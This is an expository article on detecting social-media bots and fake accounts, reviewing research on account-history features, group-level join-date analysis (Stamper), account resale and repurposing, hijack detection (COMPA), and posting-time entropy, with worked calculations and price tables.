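A value of 0.466 means that the content detector ranked a random bot above a random human slightly less than half the time. Katyal concludes that platforms should use account history as their main signal and content only to support it. Neither test used a language model, and Katyal considers the edited posts a mild version of what such a model could do.

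The content detector used only 12 features, all counts and lengths from the biography and one sampled post per account. A detector that reads hundreds of posts might do much better, so the gap between 0.977 and 0.830 reflects the limited content sampled here more than the usefulness of content in general.

### Why the history score did not move

The history score stayed at 0.981 because none of the 24 features depends on the text of a post, so the detector received the same numbers before and after the change. The score of a detector that used only follower counts would also have stayed constant, even though followers could be bought for as little as half a cent each in 2011. Katyal did not test whether the history features resist faking, which would have required changing the follower counts, posting totals and so on, and then scoring the accounts again.

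It would probably have done some damage. Katyal measured how much the combined random forest relied on each feature, and account age ranked first, at about 14% of the total. But the features an operator sets by following, posting and liking, including those counts divided by account age, add up to about 39%. Follower counts and the verified badge add more. The badge appeared on 46% of the human accounts and 1% of the bots, but Katyal acknowledges that paid verification has since made it weaker evidence.

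Katyal also removed one family of features at a time and retrained the detector. Without the age-rate family, the ROC-AUC fell from 0.981 to 0.971. The paper names four of the family's five features (posts, followers, accounts followed and likes per day). The fifth is almost certainly account age itself, since age fits none of the other families. So the detector still ranked 97% of bot-human pairs correctly without any feature that depends on the creation date.

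Removing the age features raised the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 1.9% to 2.9%, an increase of about half and more than removing any other family of features caused. Still, most of this detector's success did not depend on age. The remaining features could stand in for it because these bots had not disguised them. Age might matter far more if operators bought followers and slowed their posting, but that is an untested guess.

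The human accounts are a problem too. *Strength in Numbers* (Viswanath, Bashir and colleagues, 2015) reports that Twitter had verified only 43,901 accounts by April 2013, yet nearly half of Katyal's humans had the badge. The humans had a geometric mean of around 10,000 followers, against fewer than 200 for the bots. The detector was largely separating celebrities and institutions from bots, which is easier than separating ordinary people from bots. The reviewers who labelled the accounts had also looked at the profiles from which Katyal computed the features, so an empty profile may have led to both the label and the detector's score.

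At the start of 2018, the humans' accounts were 2,420 days old on average and the bots' were 1,429 days old. The paper's text gives the gap as about two years, but its figures give 992 days, or 2.7 years. If both groups' ages followed bell curves with the reported spreads, age alone would give a ROC-AUC of about 0.86, which is better than the content detector. But the average bot was nearly four years old, and on the same assumption, a rule that flagged accounts less than a year old would have caught only about 2% of the bots. Age separated the groups well mainly because the humans in the sample had joined so early.

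Katyal's test included no link-based detector, so it doesn't show whether account history identifies bots better than links do. Katyal mentions that detectors using the follow graph do better than detectors like this one where graph data exists, and expects the two kinds of signal to complement each other. The paper also has no second labelled dataset. Katyal scored 100 accounts from TwiBot-20, but the public sample has no labels, so the only check was that the highest-scoring accounts looked like bots, with near-empty profiles and strings of digits in their names.

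### Judging a crowd instead of an account

A single account's creation date is weak evidence of whether it is a bot, but the creation dates of a group of accounts can be much more useful. If a tenth of a politician's followers joined Twitter on 3 March 2012, for example, someone probably opened those accounts in bulk.

Viswanath, Bashir and colleagues built a detector called Stamper on this idea. They reasoned that some fake accounts are impossible to recognise individually, since an unused Sybil account looks the same as one that a real person opened and forgot. Stamper therefore checks groups instead of individual accounts. It examines everyone who contributed to a collective result, such as the reviewers of a restaurant or the followers of a celebrity, to detect whether a large share of them are fake.

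Stamper can use two kinds of information about the group's members. The first is a reputation score, which may be any count that grows with activity, such as followers or reviews that other users marked as useful. Viswanath and colleagues assume that operators can inflate these scores. The second is the date on which each account reached a given share of its current score, with 0% being the day it joined. Operators who inflate a score today can't make the platform's records show that the account had it years ago.

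The detection has four steps:

1. Take some groups that are probably free of fakes, and work out what share of each group's members falls into each range of the score or date. The average of these distributions, with equal weight for each group, is the reference distribution.
2. For every group under examination, measure how far its distribution lies from the reference.
3. Set a threshold from the spread of those distances. With Q1 as the value below which a quarter of the distances fall, and Q3 as the value below which three-quarters fall, the threshold is Q3 + 3 × (Q3 − Q1).
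4. Flag each group whose distance exceeds the threshold.

The distance in step 2 is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

D(P, Q) = Σᵢ [ P(i) × ln(P(i)/Q(i)) + Q(i) × ln(Q(i)/P(i)) ]

P(i) and Q(i) are the shares of the two groups that fall in range i, and ln is the natural logarithm. Each term simplifies to (P(i) − Q(i)) × ln(P(i)/Q(i)), which is never negative. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit.

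### A worked example with three ranges of dates

Suppose the reference group has 50% of its members from a platform's early years, 30% from its middle years and 20% from the most recent ones, or (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). A suspicious page has followers distributed as (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). The three terms are

- early: (0.5 − 0.1) × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.64
- middle: (0.3 − 0.2) × ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.04
- recent: (0.2 − 0.7) × ln(0.2/0.7) = 0.63

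and the divergence is about 1.31. The shortage of early accounts contributes as much as the excess of recent ones. If Q1 and Q3 for all the pages under examination were 0.1 and 0.2, the threshold would be 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5, and Stamper would flag the page.

The method misses light tampering because a small share of fakes produces little divergence. With the same numbers, if a page's genuine followers match the reference and new fakes make up 10% of the total, the distribution becomes (0.45, 0.27, 0.28) and the divergence is only about 0.04. If half the followers are fake, the divergence is 0.72. In this example, fakes would have to exceed about 40% of all followers before Stamper flagged the page.

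The threshold comes from the same groups that Stamper tests, which works if most of them are honest. If more than a quarter were heavily padded, Q3 would itself be a padded group's distance, and the threshold would rise with it.

Viswanath and colleagues' theoretical guarantee holds only if the members of a genuine group are a random sample of all genuine users, in which case any group of more than 100 would lie within 0.01 of the true distribution. Real groups aren't random samples. For example, a restaurant in San Francisco mostly has reviewers from San Francisco. In the Yelp test described next, 90% of the supposedly clean businesses diverged by up to 0.36 on one reputation score, and the threshold for that score was 1.2. Because Stamper has to allow for large natural differences between honest groups, it can detect tampering only when a group contains a large share of fakes.

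### Results on Yelp

Yelp, a site where users review local businesses, hides reviews that its filter marks as suspicious. Viswanath and colleagues treated the filter's decisions as correct and examined 3,579 San Francisco businesses with more than 100 reviews each. Their system, Stamper, used eight reputation scores, including the reviewers' numbers of friends, fans and photos, and flagged a business if any score exceeded its threshold.

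| Share of the business's reviews that Yelp had filtered | Businesses | Flagged by Stamper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3 (5.6%) |
| Up to 10% | 2,280 | 68 (3.0%) |
| 10% to 30% | 1,089 | 161 (14.8%) |
| 30% to 50% | 82 | 58 (70.7%) |
| More than 50% | 74 | 72 (97.3%) |

The detection rate rises steeply with the amount of tampering, much as in the worked example. The false positive rate of 5.6% is less certain than it looks, because it comes from only 54 businesses and the researchers built the reference distribution from the same 54, so those businesses should resemble it. Yelp's filter also makes mistakes. If it tends to hide reviews by people with few friends and little history, Stamper's results will match the filter's partly because both use the same evidence.

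None of the results in the table involve dates. When Viswanath and colleagues ran Stamper on Yelp join dates, it flagged only two of the heavily tampered businesses, both of which had already been caught using reputation scores. They suspect the dates added nothing because people selling Yelp reviews were not yet bothering to inflate their accounts' scores.

### Results on Twitter

The evidence for using dates comes from Twitter, where Viswanath and colleagues checked 69,409 accounts with more than 1,000 followers each for padded follower lists. For comparison, they used the followers of 30,000 verified accounts, assuming that verified users don't knowingly buy followers.

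Stamper flagged 620 accounts based on how many followers their followers had, and 1,129 based on when their followers had joined. Only 49 accounts were on both lists. Three graduate students examined 50 accounts from each list, spending 15 to 20 minutes on each account.

In this test, join dates were better than follower counts at finding accounts with fake-looking followers. Of the 50 accounts that Stamper flagged by follower counts, 48 seemed to be trading follows with other popular users, and only two had a mass of obviously fake followers. Of the 50 flagged by join dates, 33 had many followers who joined at around the same time, which the researchers defined as at least 10% on a single day or 12% within a week. Another 15 had followers who looked fake for other reasons, such as malware links or patterned names.

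Stamper flagged accounts because their join dates clustered, so the clusters don't prove that the accounts were fake. The researchers had two better checks. They bought 1,000 followers from each of ten sellers, and in nine of the ten batches the vast majority had joined on one day or a handful of days. They also tracked clustered and unclustered accounts for six months, during which Twitter suspended 36% of the clustered accounts and 0.38% of the others.

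The simple clustering rule was applied to all 2.1 million Twitter accounts with more than 1,000 followers. It flagged 89,728 of them, about 4%, and more than 23 million of their followers. The search was for previously unidentified tampering, so there is no list of true cases from which to count how many the rule missed.

In another Twitter test, Viswanath (2016), in *Towards Trustworthy Social Computing Systems*, applied Stamper, using only join dates, to 14,575 popular links, retweeted posts and trending topics, each with more than 500 participants. It flagged 704. In a manual check of 138 flagged items, 137 had participants who behaved suspiciously. This suggests that false alarms were rare, but because the check covered only flagged items, it doesn't measure how many suspicious items Stamper missed.

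These results are good evidence that operators in 2012 to 2014 opened accounts in bulk and used them soon afterwards. Hardly anyone was checking join dates at the time, so operators had little reason to hide them. The tests therefore don't show how well the signal would work once operators knew about it, a question Viswanath and colleagues address only by argument.

### Why a suspended old account is hard to replace

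When Twitter suspends a bot account, the operator can usually open another that is just as good, and learns something about what to avoid. Viswanath and colleagues argue that checks on dates change this, because the replacement is necessarily new. An operator who wants a group of fake accounts to resemble a group of genuine ones needs accounts from every period of the platform's life. If the platform suspends an account from 2008, the operator cannot create another one from 2008. Each suspension therefore shrinks the operator's stock, and the loss lasts at least until the older generation of users has left the platform.

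There were also few very old fakes to begin with. The researchers checked 2.3 million accounts and found that Twitter had suspended only 0.036% of those opened in its first two years, compared with as many as 40% of those opened on the worst days later on. Operators had not been interested in Twitter when it was small. In principle they could open accounts on every new site in case one succeeds, but the researchers think this would cost far too much because so many sites fail.

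The argument is sound if the platform finds and suspends the old fakes first, and if operators can't get old accounts from the people who opened them. Viswanath and colleagues say their guarantees do not cover hijacked accounts or real users who collude, but add that an operator would still have to pick those accounts carefully to match the normal spread of dates and scores.

Early accounts also matter less as a platform grows. If 5% of a genuine group dates from the first two years but 1% of a padded group does, those years add only about 0.06 (0.04 × ln 5) to the divergence. An excess of recent accounts more often reveals a padded group, but an operator can avoid that by waiting for the accounts to age.

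### Accounts prepared years ahead

Viswanath and colleagues concede that operators could open accounts today for use several years later, but argue that this would cost too much because Stamper can examine more than join dates. It can also use the dates on which an account reached 10%, 25% or 50% of its current reputation.

Suppose two accounts joined on the same day in 2009 and each has 200 followers. A real person's account got its 50th follower in 2010 and its 100th in 2011. The other account sat unused until 2013 and then gained all 200 in one week. Their join dates are identical, but the second account reached 25% of its followers about three years after the first did, and 50% about two years after. To make the second account look real, its operator would have had to add followers gradually over the whole period, as real users do, and repeat this for thousands of accounts.

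This is a plausible defence, but the researchers did not test it. Their experiments with dates used only the join date, which was the easiest to collect. An account opened and left alone for years would have passed the join-date check. The claim that gradual preparation is uneconomic rests on asking prices from eight sellers, which Viswanath and colleagues say are not a rigorous proof.

The join-date check has also become weaker over time. An operator can't backdate an account's creation, but the account ages without any work by the operator. The accounts that operators opened in 2012, on days when up to 40% of new accounts were bad enough for Twitter to suspend, are now about fourteen years old if Twitter never caught them.

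Viswanath and colleagues state two other limits of Stamper. It needs groups of about 100 or more, because a small group's distribution varies too much by chance, so it can't detect a bot that joins an argument among twenty people. It is also unreliable when fakes make up less than about 10% of the group. They add that Stamper finds padded groups but doesn't identify the individual fakes, so an operator can reuse the accounts unless another detector removes them.

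### Creation dates and the order of followers

Creation dates can also show roughly when links formed, which a static graph leaves out. Twitter listed an account's followers in the order they followed, but without dates. Users can't follow anyone before they join, so if the 500th follower joined in March 2015, every later follower must have followed in March 2015 or afterwards. The earliest possible time for each follow is therefore the newest creation date among that follower and those before it. For popular accounts, which new users follow all the time, this is close to the real time.

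*Unsupervised detection of coordinated fake-follower campaigns on social media* (Zouzou and Varol, 2024) describes a method for finding batches of accounts with similar creation dates that followed the same account one after another. The method slides a window along the account's follower list, counts the followers in each window by creation date and compares the counts across windows. A block of 150 consecutive followers created in the same month stands out if other windows contain five or ten from that month.

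The researchers first added artificial batches to the follower lists of 2,834 users of Dribbble, a network for designers where they expected few fake followers. Their method detected the batches with a ROC-AUC of about 0.87, compared with 0.71 for the best of four general-purpose methods. They then applied it to the followers of 1,318 Turkish politicians and media outlets on Twitter. Two people who checked a sample by hand agreed with the method on 93% and 98% of the accounts. A version of Botometer that uses only profile information gave low scores to some of the suspicious batches, so comparing dates across a group flagged accounts that individual profiles did not.

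This method compares followers with the rest of the same list, so it can find a small batch of fakes among many genuine followers, which Stamper does poorly. When most of the followers are fake, however, most of the comparison group is fake too, and the method gives the fakes normal scores. Stamper works best in that case because it compares the list with an outside reference. A platform could run both, since they need little more than creation dates and follower lists.

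Creation dates can raise suspicion even before accounts have followed anyone. In *Investigating coordinated account creation using burst detection and network analysis*, Bellutta and Carley (2023) collected 541 million tweets about the 2020 US elections from 21 million accounts. They counted how many of the accounts were created on each day of the previous ten years, and called a day a burst if its count was well above the average for the surrounding weeks. Accounts created on burst days behaved more alike, were more likely to be bots and were more likely to share links to unreliable sites, even after the researchers controlled for account age.

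This comparison uses averages for whole days, and many of the accounts created on a burst day belong to real people. Some bursts probably followed news events that brought many new users to Twitter at once. Bellutta and Carley therefore advise against using bursts alone, and suggest that a platform temporarily limit the reach of such accounts while it gathers other evidence. An operator who knows about the check can open a few accounts a day instead of thousands, but then has to wait longer for the accounts to be ready.

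## Old accounts that are bought, hijacked or repurposed

Instead of waiting for new accounts to age, an operator can take over accounts opened years ago. The creation date of such an account is accurate, but it doesn't show who controls the account now. An operator can get an old account in four ways, which leave different traces.

| How the operator gets the account | Whose activity makes up its history | What changes when the bot starts work |
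|---|---|---|
| Buys it | The seller's or a previous owner's | The person in control, and usually the posts |
| Hijacks it | A real user's, who may still be using it | Some of the posts, often also the app that sends them |
| Gives an existing account of their own a new identity | The operator's | The name and subject, and sometimes the old posts disappear |
| Opens it and leaves it dormant | Nobody's | A long silence ends |

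An account can be both bought and repurposed. *Misleading Repurposing on Twitter* (Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer, 2020) describes a Turkish account that began with the persona of an attractive woman posting romantic quotes. When it reached 40,000 followers, its owner sold it on an underground forum. The buyer deleted the old posts, changed the name and picture, and used the account to attack a civic group during the 2015 elections. In September 2022 the account still had 34,000 followers.

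### What age costs

An account's age is worth paying for because platforms have treated old accounts more leniently. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, explain that a platform would disable a new account on weak early signs of abuse but needed much stronger evidence to disable an older one, because it did not want to lock out real users. Merchants therefore advertised "pre-aged" accounts.

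With Twitter's permission, the team bought about 121,000 accounts from 27 merchants between June 2012 and April 2013. They paid between $0.01 and $0.20 per account, with a median of $0.04. The median account was 31 days old when sold, but one merchant's accounts had a median age of 323 days and also cost $0.04 each. Two merchants whose accounts were less than a day old charged between $0.01 and $0.03. Ten months of age seems to have added no more than a few cents, though this comparison is rough because the merchants differed in other ways too.

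The accounts were also safe to store. Of the purchased accounts that stayed dormant, Twitter eventually suspended only 8%.

Sellers asked more for old accounts than for new ones. Viswanath and colleagues reported in 2015 that the asking price was $15 for a four-year-old Facebook account and $0.51 for a new one, a ratio of about 29. On Twitter the prices were $1 and $0.09, a ratio of about 11. A Twitter account with 200 real, active followers cost $5, five times the price of a four-year-old one.

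More recent figures don't separate the effect of age on an account's price. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Acharya and colleagues, 2024) covers 38,253 accounts listed for sale on 11 public marketplaces between February and June 2024. The median asking price was $17 on X and $14 on Facebook, but many of these accounts came with thousands of followers. *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) describes a University of Cambridge index of fake-account prices. The index tracks the price of the text-message code that a platform requires for a new account, which averaged $0.10 for X and $0.08 for Meta in the year to July 2025.

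| Period | What the price buys | One account | 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Twitter account, median of all purchases | $0.04 | $40 |
| 2015 | New Twitter account | $0.09 | $90 |
| 2015 | Four-year-old Twitter account | $1 | $1,000 |
| 2015 | New Facebook account | $0.51 | $510 |
| 2015 | Four-year-old Facebook account | $15 | $15,000 |
| 2024 | X account of any age, often with followers | $17 | $17,000 |
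| 2024–25 | Phone verification for a new X account | $0.10 | $100 |

### Would the price deter a campaign of 1,000 accounts?

At the 2015 prices, a campaign that used four-year-old Twitter accounts would have paid $1,000 instead of $90. That would hardly deter a company or a government. The batch would have cost less than the $1,550 that Yang and colleagues cite for a single account. On Facebook the cost would have risen from $510 to $15,000, which might deter a small-time spammer but not a well-funded political campaign.

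Whether the premium is worth paying also depends on how long the accounts last. A four-year-old Twitter account would cost less per day of use than a new one if it survived more than eleven times as long. None of these studies measured whether it does.

The real cost is probably higher than the asking price. Viswanath and colleagues did not buy any accounts, so they could not check that the old ones worked. In the 2012–13 purchases, eight merchants tried to sell the team duplicates, and somebody else logged in to 10% of the accounts after the sale. An operator who pays extra for a four-year-old account may get one that the seller can still log in to.

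The supply of old accounts may limit buyers more than the price does. Beluri and colleagues found only 3,319 X accounts for sale on the 11 marketplaces. Across all platforms, about 30% of the accounts whose profiles they could see dated from before 2020. If that share holds for X, about 1,000 of the X accounts were that old, and a single campaign of this size would have had to buy nearly all of them. But the true supply was probably much larger, because the researchers left out another 47 markets that did not show which accounts they were selling, and bulk sellers have little reason to show that.

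A platform can raise the price of all accounts by making registration harder. The Cambridge team found that a phone verification cost $4.93 on average in Japan, about 19 times the $0.26 average in the United States, and attributed high prices like Japan's to SIM card costs and photo-ID rules. By comparison, four years of age multiplied the price of a Twitter account by 11 in 2015.

Accounts opened in bulk also keep traces of their registration, however long they sit unused. Thomas and colleagues searched a year of Twitter registrations for patterns that the merchants' software had left in account names and the sign-up process. They identified several million suspect accounts, and Twitter disabled 95% of those that came from the 27 merchants. Immediately afterwards, 90% of the accounts the team bought were suspended on arrival, although prices did not rise noticeably. The researchers warn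 that the method works on past registrations, which merchants can't change, but would lose accuracy once merchants adapted.

### How common repurposing is

Elmas and colleagues define misleading repurposing as a substantial change that gives an account a new identity or purpose and hides its past from the public. The definition excludes a user who changes her surname when she marries and an official account that passes openly from one president to the next.

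The researchers looked for cases on Twitter in an archive of 1% of all tweets from September 2011 to June 2020, which included a snapshot of the author's profile with each tweet. Of the 446 million accounts in the archive, 59 million (13%) had changed their screen name, the handle that begins with @. The researchers compared profiles before and after these changes, labelled some of them by hand, and trained a classifier on the labels. The classifier relied most on how much the name and description had changed and whether any trace of the old identity remained.

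Elmas and colleagues ran the classifier on 1.57 million accounts that had at least 5,000 followers and were active in the first half of 2020. They estimate that 106,548 of these accounts, about 7%, had been repurposed a total of 180,689 times. By May 2022 Twitter had suspended 20.7% of the repurposed accounts. The researchers suggest that the share was low because Twitter's rules did not explicitly forbid repurposing.

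The estimate gives an order of magnitude at best. Annotators reviewed a sample of 1,000 popular accounts that an early version of the classifier picked out. They judged 562 repurposed and 127 not repurposed, and reached no clear verdict on the other 311. On the clear cases, the best version of the classifier found 93% of the repurposed accounts but also flagged 37% of those that were not repurposed.

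YouTube is easier to study because every channel keeps the same ID when its name changes. Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin (2025), in *Chameleon Channels*, followed 4,641 channels that owners had put up for sale on Fameswap, a marketplace for social media accounts, between October 2024 and March 2025. In that time, 1,024 took on an unrelated identity. Half of the handle changes came within 28.5 days of the listing.

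The repurposed channels kept gaining subscribers on average, often substantially, while channels for sale that kept their identity grew slowly. Cuevas and colleagues infer that most subscribers did not notice the change, although new subscribers may have hidden some departures. About 85% of the listed channels still existed after 200 days, and repurposing made no significant difference to their survival.

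The researchers also took a random sample of about 1.4 million channels from an analytics site. Between January and March 2025, about 0.25% of them changed identity, roughly a third of those that changed their handle. Neither this study nor the Twitter one tested whether software ran the accounts after the change, so the figures show how easily an account's past can be separated from its present use, but not how many bots exploit this.

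### Deleting the old posts

An account that switches from posting cat videos to posting about an election looks odd, unless its owner deletes the old posts. Elmas and colleagues looked for such deletions by comparing each account's tweet count before and after a change of screen name. The count fell in 519 of 1,595 repurposings (32%) and in 75 of 1,385 other name changes (5%). Some repurposed accounts lost as much as 96% of their tweets.

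The method detects only a net fall in an account's tweet count. An account that deleted 500 tweets and posted 600 new ones between two snapshots would show an increase, so 32% is a minimum. A fall is also weak evidence that any single account was repurposed, because people delete old posts for privacy or out of embarrassment. If one in 100 accounts that change their screen name were repurposed, then at these rates only about 6% of the accounts that changed their name and lost tweets would be repurposed.

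An account's owner can delete posts but can't change the creation date, so deleting the earliest posts leaves a gap between that date and the first visible post. Elmas and colleagues cite reports by the Stanford Internet Observatory on suspended accounts from the Middle East whose first visible tweet came at least three years after the account's creation. The observatory suspected that the owners had deleted earlier tweets but could not prove it without the accounts' old handles. A person who opened an account and did not use it for three years would leave the same gap. The platform can tell the two cases apart if it keeps a log of the account's activity.

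On YouTube, the oldest video on a repurposed Fameswap channel was on average less than a sixth as old as the oldest video on an ordinary channel. The owners may have removed older videos, or the channels that people sell may be young, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Looking for a break in behaviour

If an account has changed hands, its new posts may differ from its old ones. Katyal suggests looking for such a break in bought accounts but did not test the idea. The best-documented test concerns hijacked accounts. Thomas, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Consequences of Connectivity*, identified 14 million victims on Twitter.

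Egele, Stringhini and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks*, describe a system called COMPA, which works in four steps:

1. Build a profile of each account from its past posts. The profile records the hours at which the account posts, the app it uses, its languages, its hashtags, the websites it links to, the users it addresses and, on Facebook, how many of its messages go to people in the same local network.
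2. Score each new post on every feature from 0 (normal for this account) to 1 (never seen before).
3. Multiply the scores by weights learned from labelled examples and add them up. If the total exceeds a threshold, the post breaks the profile.
4. Look for similar posts from other accounts at around the same time, and flag the whole group if enough of them break their own accounts' profiles.

Suppose an account has posted 21 times, 12 in English and nine in German, for an average of 10.5 posts per language. A new post in English scores 0 because English is above the average. German is below it, so a German post scores 1 − 9/21, or about 0.57. A post in Russian, which the account has never used, scores 1.

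On Twitter, the learned weight for language was 0.58, so even the Russian post adds only that much to the total. The app had by far the largest weight, 3.3, so an account that has always posted from a phone looks much more suspicious if it suddenly posts through an unfamiliar app than if it changes language. The researchers learned these weights from 5,236 messages, of which only 94 were malicious.

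### COMPA's error rates

The first three steps are not enough for ordinary users, who try new apps and take up new interests. When the researchers tested the latest posts of 64,368 randomly chosen Twitter accounts, 4% did not fit the account's profile. The team was collecting about 15 million tweets a day, so checking all of them would have raised some 600,000 alarms daily, nearly all of them false.

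The fourth step removes most of these. COMPA treats two posts as similar if they share four consecutive words or a link, and the share of posts that must break their profiles depends on the size of the group, n:

required share = the larger of 10% and 82% − 0.5% × n

COMPA requires 72% of the posts in a group of 20 to break their accounts' profiles, 32% in a group of 100, and 10% in any group of 144 or more. If 4% of genuine posts break their profiles, a group of 20 would contain less than one break on average, so the 15 needed to reach 72% are very unlikely to occur by chance. They can still have an innocent cause, such as a fitness app that posts the same template for every user and so breaks the profiles of everyone who has just installed it. COMPA therefore exempts such apps once many people have used them for some time.

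From May to August 2011, Egele and colleagues ran COMPA on 1.4 billion tweets. When it grouped tweets by text, it flagged 343,229 accounts, 12,382 (3.6%) of them by mistake. The share of all legitimate accounts wrongly flagged would be far lower. The researchers estimate that COMPA missed roughly 4% of hijacked accounts, but this is less certain because nobody had a full list of them.

Accounts run by companies and news organisations often post so regularly that a single unusual tweet can reveal a hijack. Of 78 popular accounts, 28 had no tweets that departed from their usual pattern among their latest 100. In April 2013, hijackers of the Associated Press account falsely reported an explosion at the White House, and US share prices briefly fell by about 1%. The agency normally posted through a publishing tool and included a link, but the false report came from Twitter's website and had none.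 COMPA would have flagged this tweet and three other well-known hijacks, but the researchers had set its threshold to catch those four cases, so this is weak evidence that it would catch others. At the same threshold, 47 of *The Guardian*'s latest 100 tweets would have raised an alarm, probably because several people ran the account.

Egele and colleagues acknowledge that an informed attacker could post in line with an account's profile or vary the messages so that COMPA does not group them. They argue that matching the profile would take a lot of time and data. They tested neither tactic, and the 2011 figures come from campaigns whose operators did not know the detector existed.

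### Old accounts without a break to find

COMPA needs at least ten past posts to build a profile, so it can't judge an account that somebody opened and left unused. Egele and colleagues consider such accounts a minor threat because they are new or barely active, but merchants sell them by the thousand. Posting again after a long silence is a change in behavior, but many real users come back to forgotten accounts. In the Twitter study of repurposing, long dormancy beforehand was typical of accounts that Twitter had linked to state campaigns, but not of popular accounts in general.

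An operator who gives an existing account a new identity may keep the same app and posting hours, which leaves COMPA's most heavily weighted feature unchanged. The writing might still change, and Elmas and colleagues tested this with a classifier that compared tweet style before and after each name change. On its own, it found 57% of the repurposed accounts in the state-linked set and 35.5% of the popular ones. They had only a 1% sample of each account's tweets, so a platform with all of them could probably do better.

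When a seller deletes an account's old posts, outside researchers lose the data they would use to build a profile of its past behaviour. The platform still has that data if it keeps its own record. Egele and colleagues add that a platform could use data that outsiders never see, such as the IP address from which a user connects. This data would often change after an account was sold, even if its posts did not.

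### What users can see

Platforms differ in how much of this history they show to the public. Elmas and colleagues reported that, at the time of their study, Facebook kept a log of old names and told followers of popular accounts about any change. Reddit did not allow name changes, while Twitter and YouTube had no such safeguards. In November 2025, X introduced a panel that shows when an account joined, which country or region it is based in, and how often its username has changed.

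The join date on this panel stays the same when an account is sold. The country label is more informative, but the Cambridge team points out that many vendors in its study sell ways around such labels. A count of username changes can alert users to a possible change of identity, though it does not show what the account used to be. Many ordinary people will also have such changes on record, since 59 million accounts in the Twitter archive had changed their screen name.

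Neither the Cambridge team nor Elmas and colleagues measured whether such displays help users recognise a repurposed account. The YouTube results suggest that few people would look for the information. Handles and titles are visible to every subscriber, and most subscribers stayed after both had changed. A notice sent to followers, as on Facebook, would at least reach people who never open the profile.

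## When a single account posts

A new owner can delete an account's old posts, but the platform still has a record of when the account acted, usually to the second. These timestamps can show that software does the posting, whoever owns the account. In 2011, Yang and colleagues rated timing features easy to fake, but they considered only average speeds. Timestamps can also reveal posts that bunch at certain minutes of the hour, gaps that are too even, activity with no breaks for sleep, and long sessions with no signs of fatigue. An operator can hide some of these patterns without reducing output, but not others.

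### Posts that follow the clock

People rarely check the clock before they post, so over time their posts fall about equally often in each minute of the hour. Scheduling software tends to start its jobs at round times. Suppose an account has published 120 posts, which means about two for each of the 60 minutes. If software posts every quarter of an hour, 30 posts fall on each of four minutes and none on the other 56. The chi-squared statistic, a standard measure of how far counts depart from what one would expect, adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over all the minutes:

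4 × (30 − 2)²/2 + 56 × (0 − 2)²/2 = 1,680

Posts at random minutes would give a value of around 59. A value near 0 is also suspicious, because 120 human posts would almost never include exactly two in each minute of the hour. The same test works for the seconds within a minute.

According to Lantern, which makes software for getting around internet censorship, the 2013 paper *Five Incidents, One Theme* found that spam drowning out protesters on Twitter spiked at particular minutes of the hour. The spam peaked at 5 minutes past the hour in one incident in Russia and at 15 minutes past in one in Mexico. Yet in both campaigns the volume rose and fell over the day along with genuine traffic. Lantern's summary treats this as deliberate disguise, but an operator who wanted to post while readers were awake would have chosen the same hours.

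Tweeting at round intervals suggests that an account is a bot but doesn't prove it. In *Measuring bot and human behavioral dynamics*, Pozzana and Ferrara (2018) studied 16 million tweets from the two weeks before the final round of the 2017 French presidential election. Gaps of exactly 10, 15 or 30 minutes between tweets were unusually common among bots, but they were also somewhat more common than expected among accounts labelled human, some of which presumably used schedulers.

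An operator can remove the spikes by adding a random delay to each post, without posting any less. If the delays are slightly uneven, a detector can find the flaw in a long record. Suppose 3% of a bot's posts fall in one particular minute of the hour, where chance would put 1.7%. In 100 posts that means three instead of two, a difference too small to detect. In 10,000 posts it means 300 instead of 167, about ten standard deviations too many. Accumulated history makes small flaws in an imitation measurable, but only if the account posts a lot.

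### The entropy of the gaps

The gaps between a person's posts follow an uneven pattern. In *Understanding the Heavy Tailed Dynamics in Human Behavior* (2015), four example Twitter users had far more very long gaps than random posting would produce, and their gaps tended to cluster around two lengths. *Evidence of Online Performance Deterioration in User Sessions on Reddit* (2016) reports a similar pattern for Reddit comments, with peaks at a few minutes and about a day.

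Entropy measures how unpredictable the gaps are. A detector sorts them into bins, such as under 10 minutes, 10 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to six hours, and longer. If pᵢ is the share of gaps in bin i, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

A bot that posts exactly every hour has all the gaps between its posts in the third bin, so its entropy is H = −1 × log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If an account's gaps are spread evenly over the four bins, H = −4 × ¼ × log₂ ¼ = 2 bits, the maximum for four bins.

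This calculation ignores the order of the gaps, so a bot that cycles through four different gaps in a fixed rotation also scores 2 bits. A detector can catch it by calculating how unpredictable each gap is given the previous one, which is the entropy of pairs of neighbouring gaps minus the entropy of single gaps. The rotating bot produces only four different pairs, equally often, which gives 2 − 2 = 0 bits. If the same four gaps come in random order, all 16 pairs are equally common, which gives 4 − 2 = 2 bits.

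| Posting pattern (made-up examples) | Share of gaps in the four bins | Entropy | Entropy given the previous gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 0, 0, 100%, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four gaps in fixed rotation | 25% each | 2 | 0 |
| Four gaps in random order | 25% each | 2 | 2 |
| A person who posts in bursts | 50%, 25%, 12.5%, 12.5% | 1.75 | below 1.75 |

The person's score in the last column is lower because short gaps tend to follow short gaps, so the bot with random gaps scores higher than the person. A detector that treats high entropy as proof of a human would classify that bot as human. *Detecting Influence Campaigns in Social Networks Using the Ising Model* (2018) cites earlier work showing that bots are easy to detect when they post at random times, but detecting them this way requires a detector that also looks for too much disorder.

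### Humans, bots and cyborgs

*Detecting Automation of Twitter Accounts* (Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues, 2012) describes a detector built around the entropy of the gaps between an account's posts. Reviewers read the posts of Twitter accounts and labelled 2,000 as humans, 2,000 as bots and 2,000 as cyborgs, which mix manual and automatic posting. The detector calculated entropy only for accounts with more than 100 posts. In a short record, almost every longer sequence of gaps occurs just once, so each gap seems fully determined by the ones before it and even a person looks predictable. The detector corrected for this by adding a term that grows with the share of sequences that occur only once.

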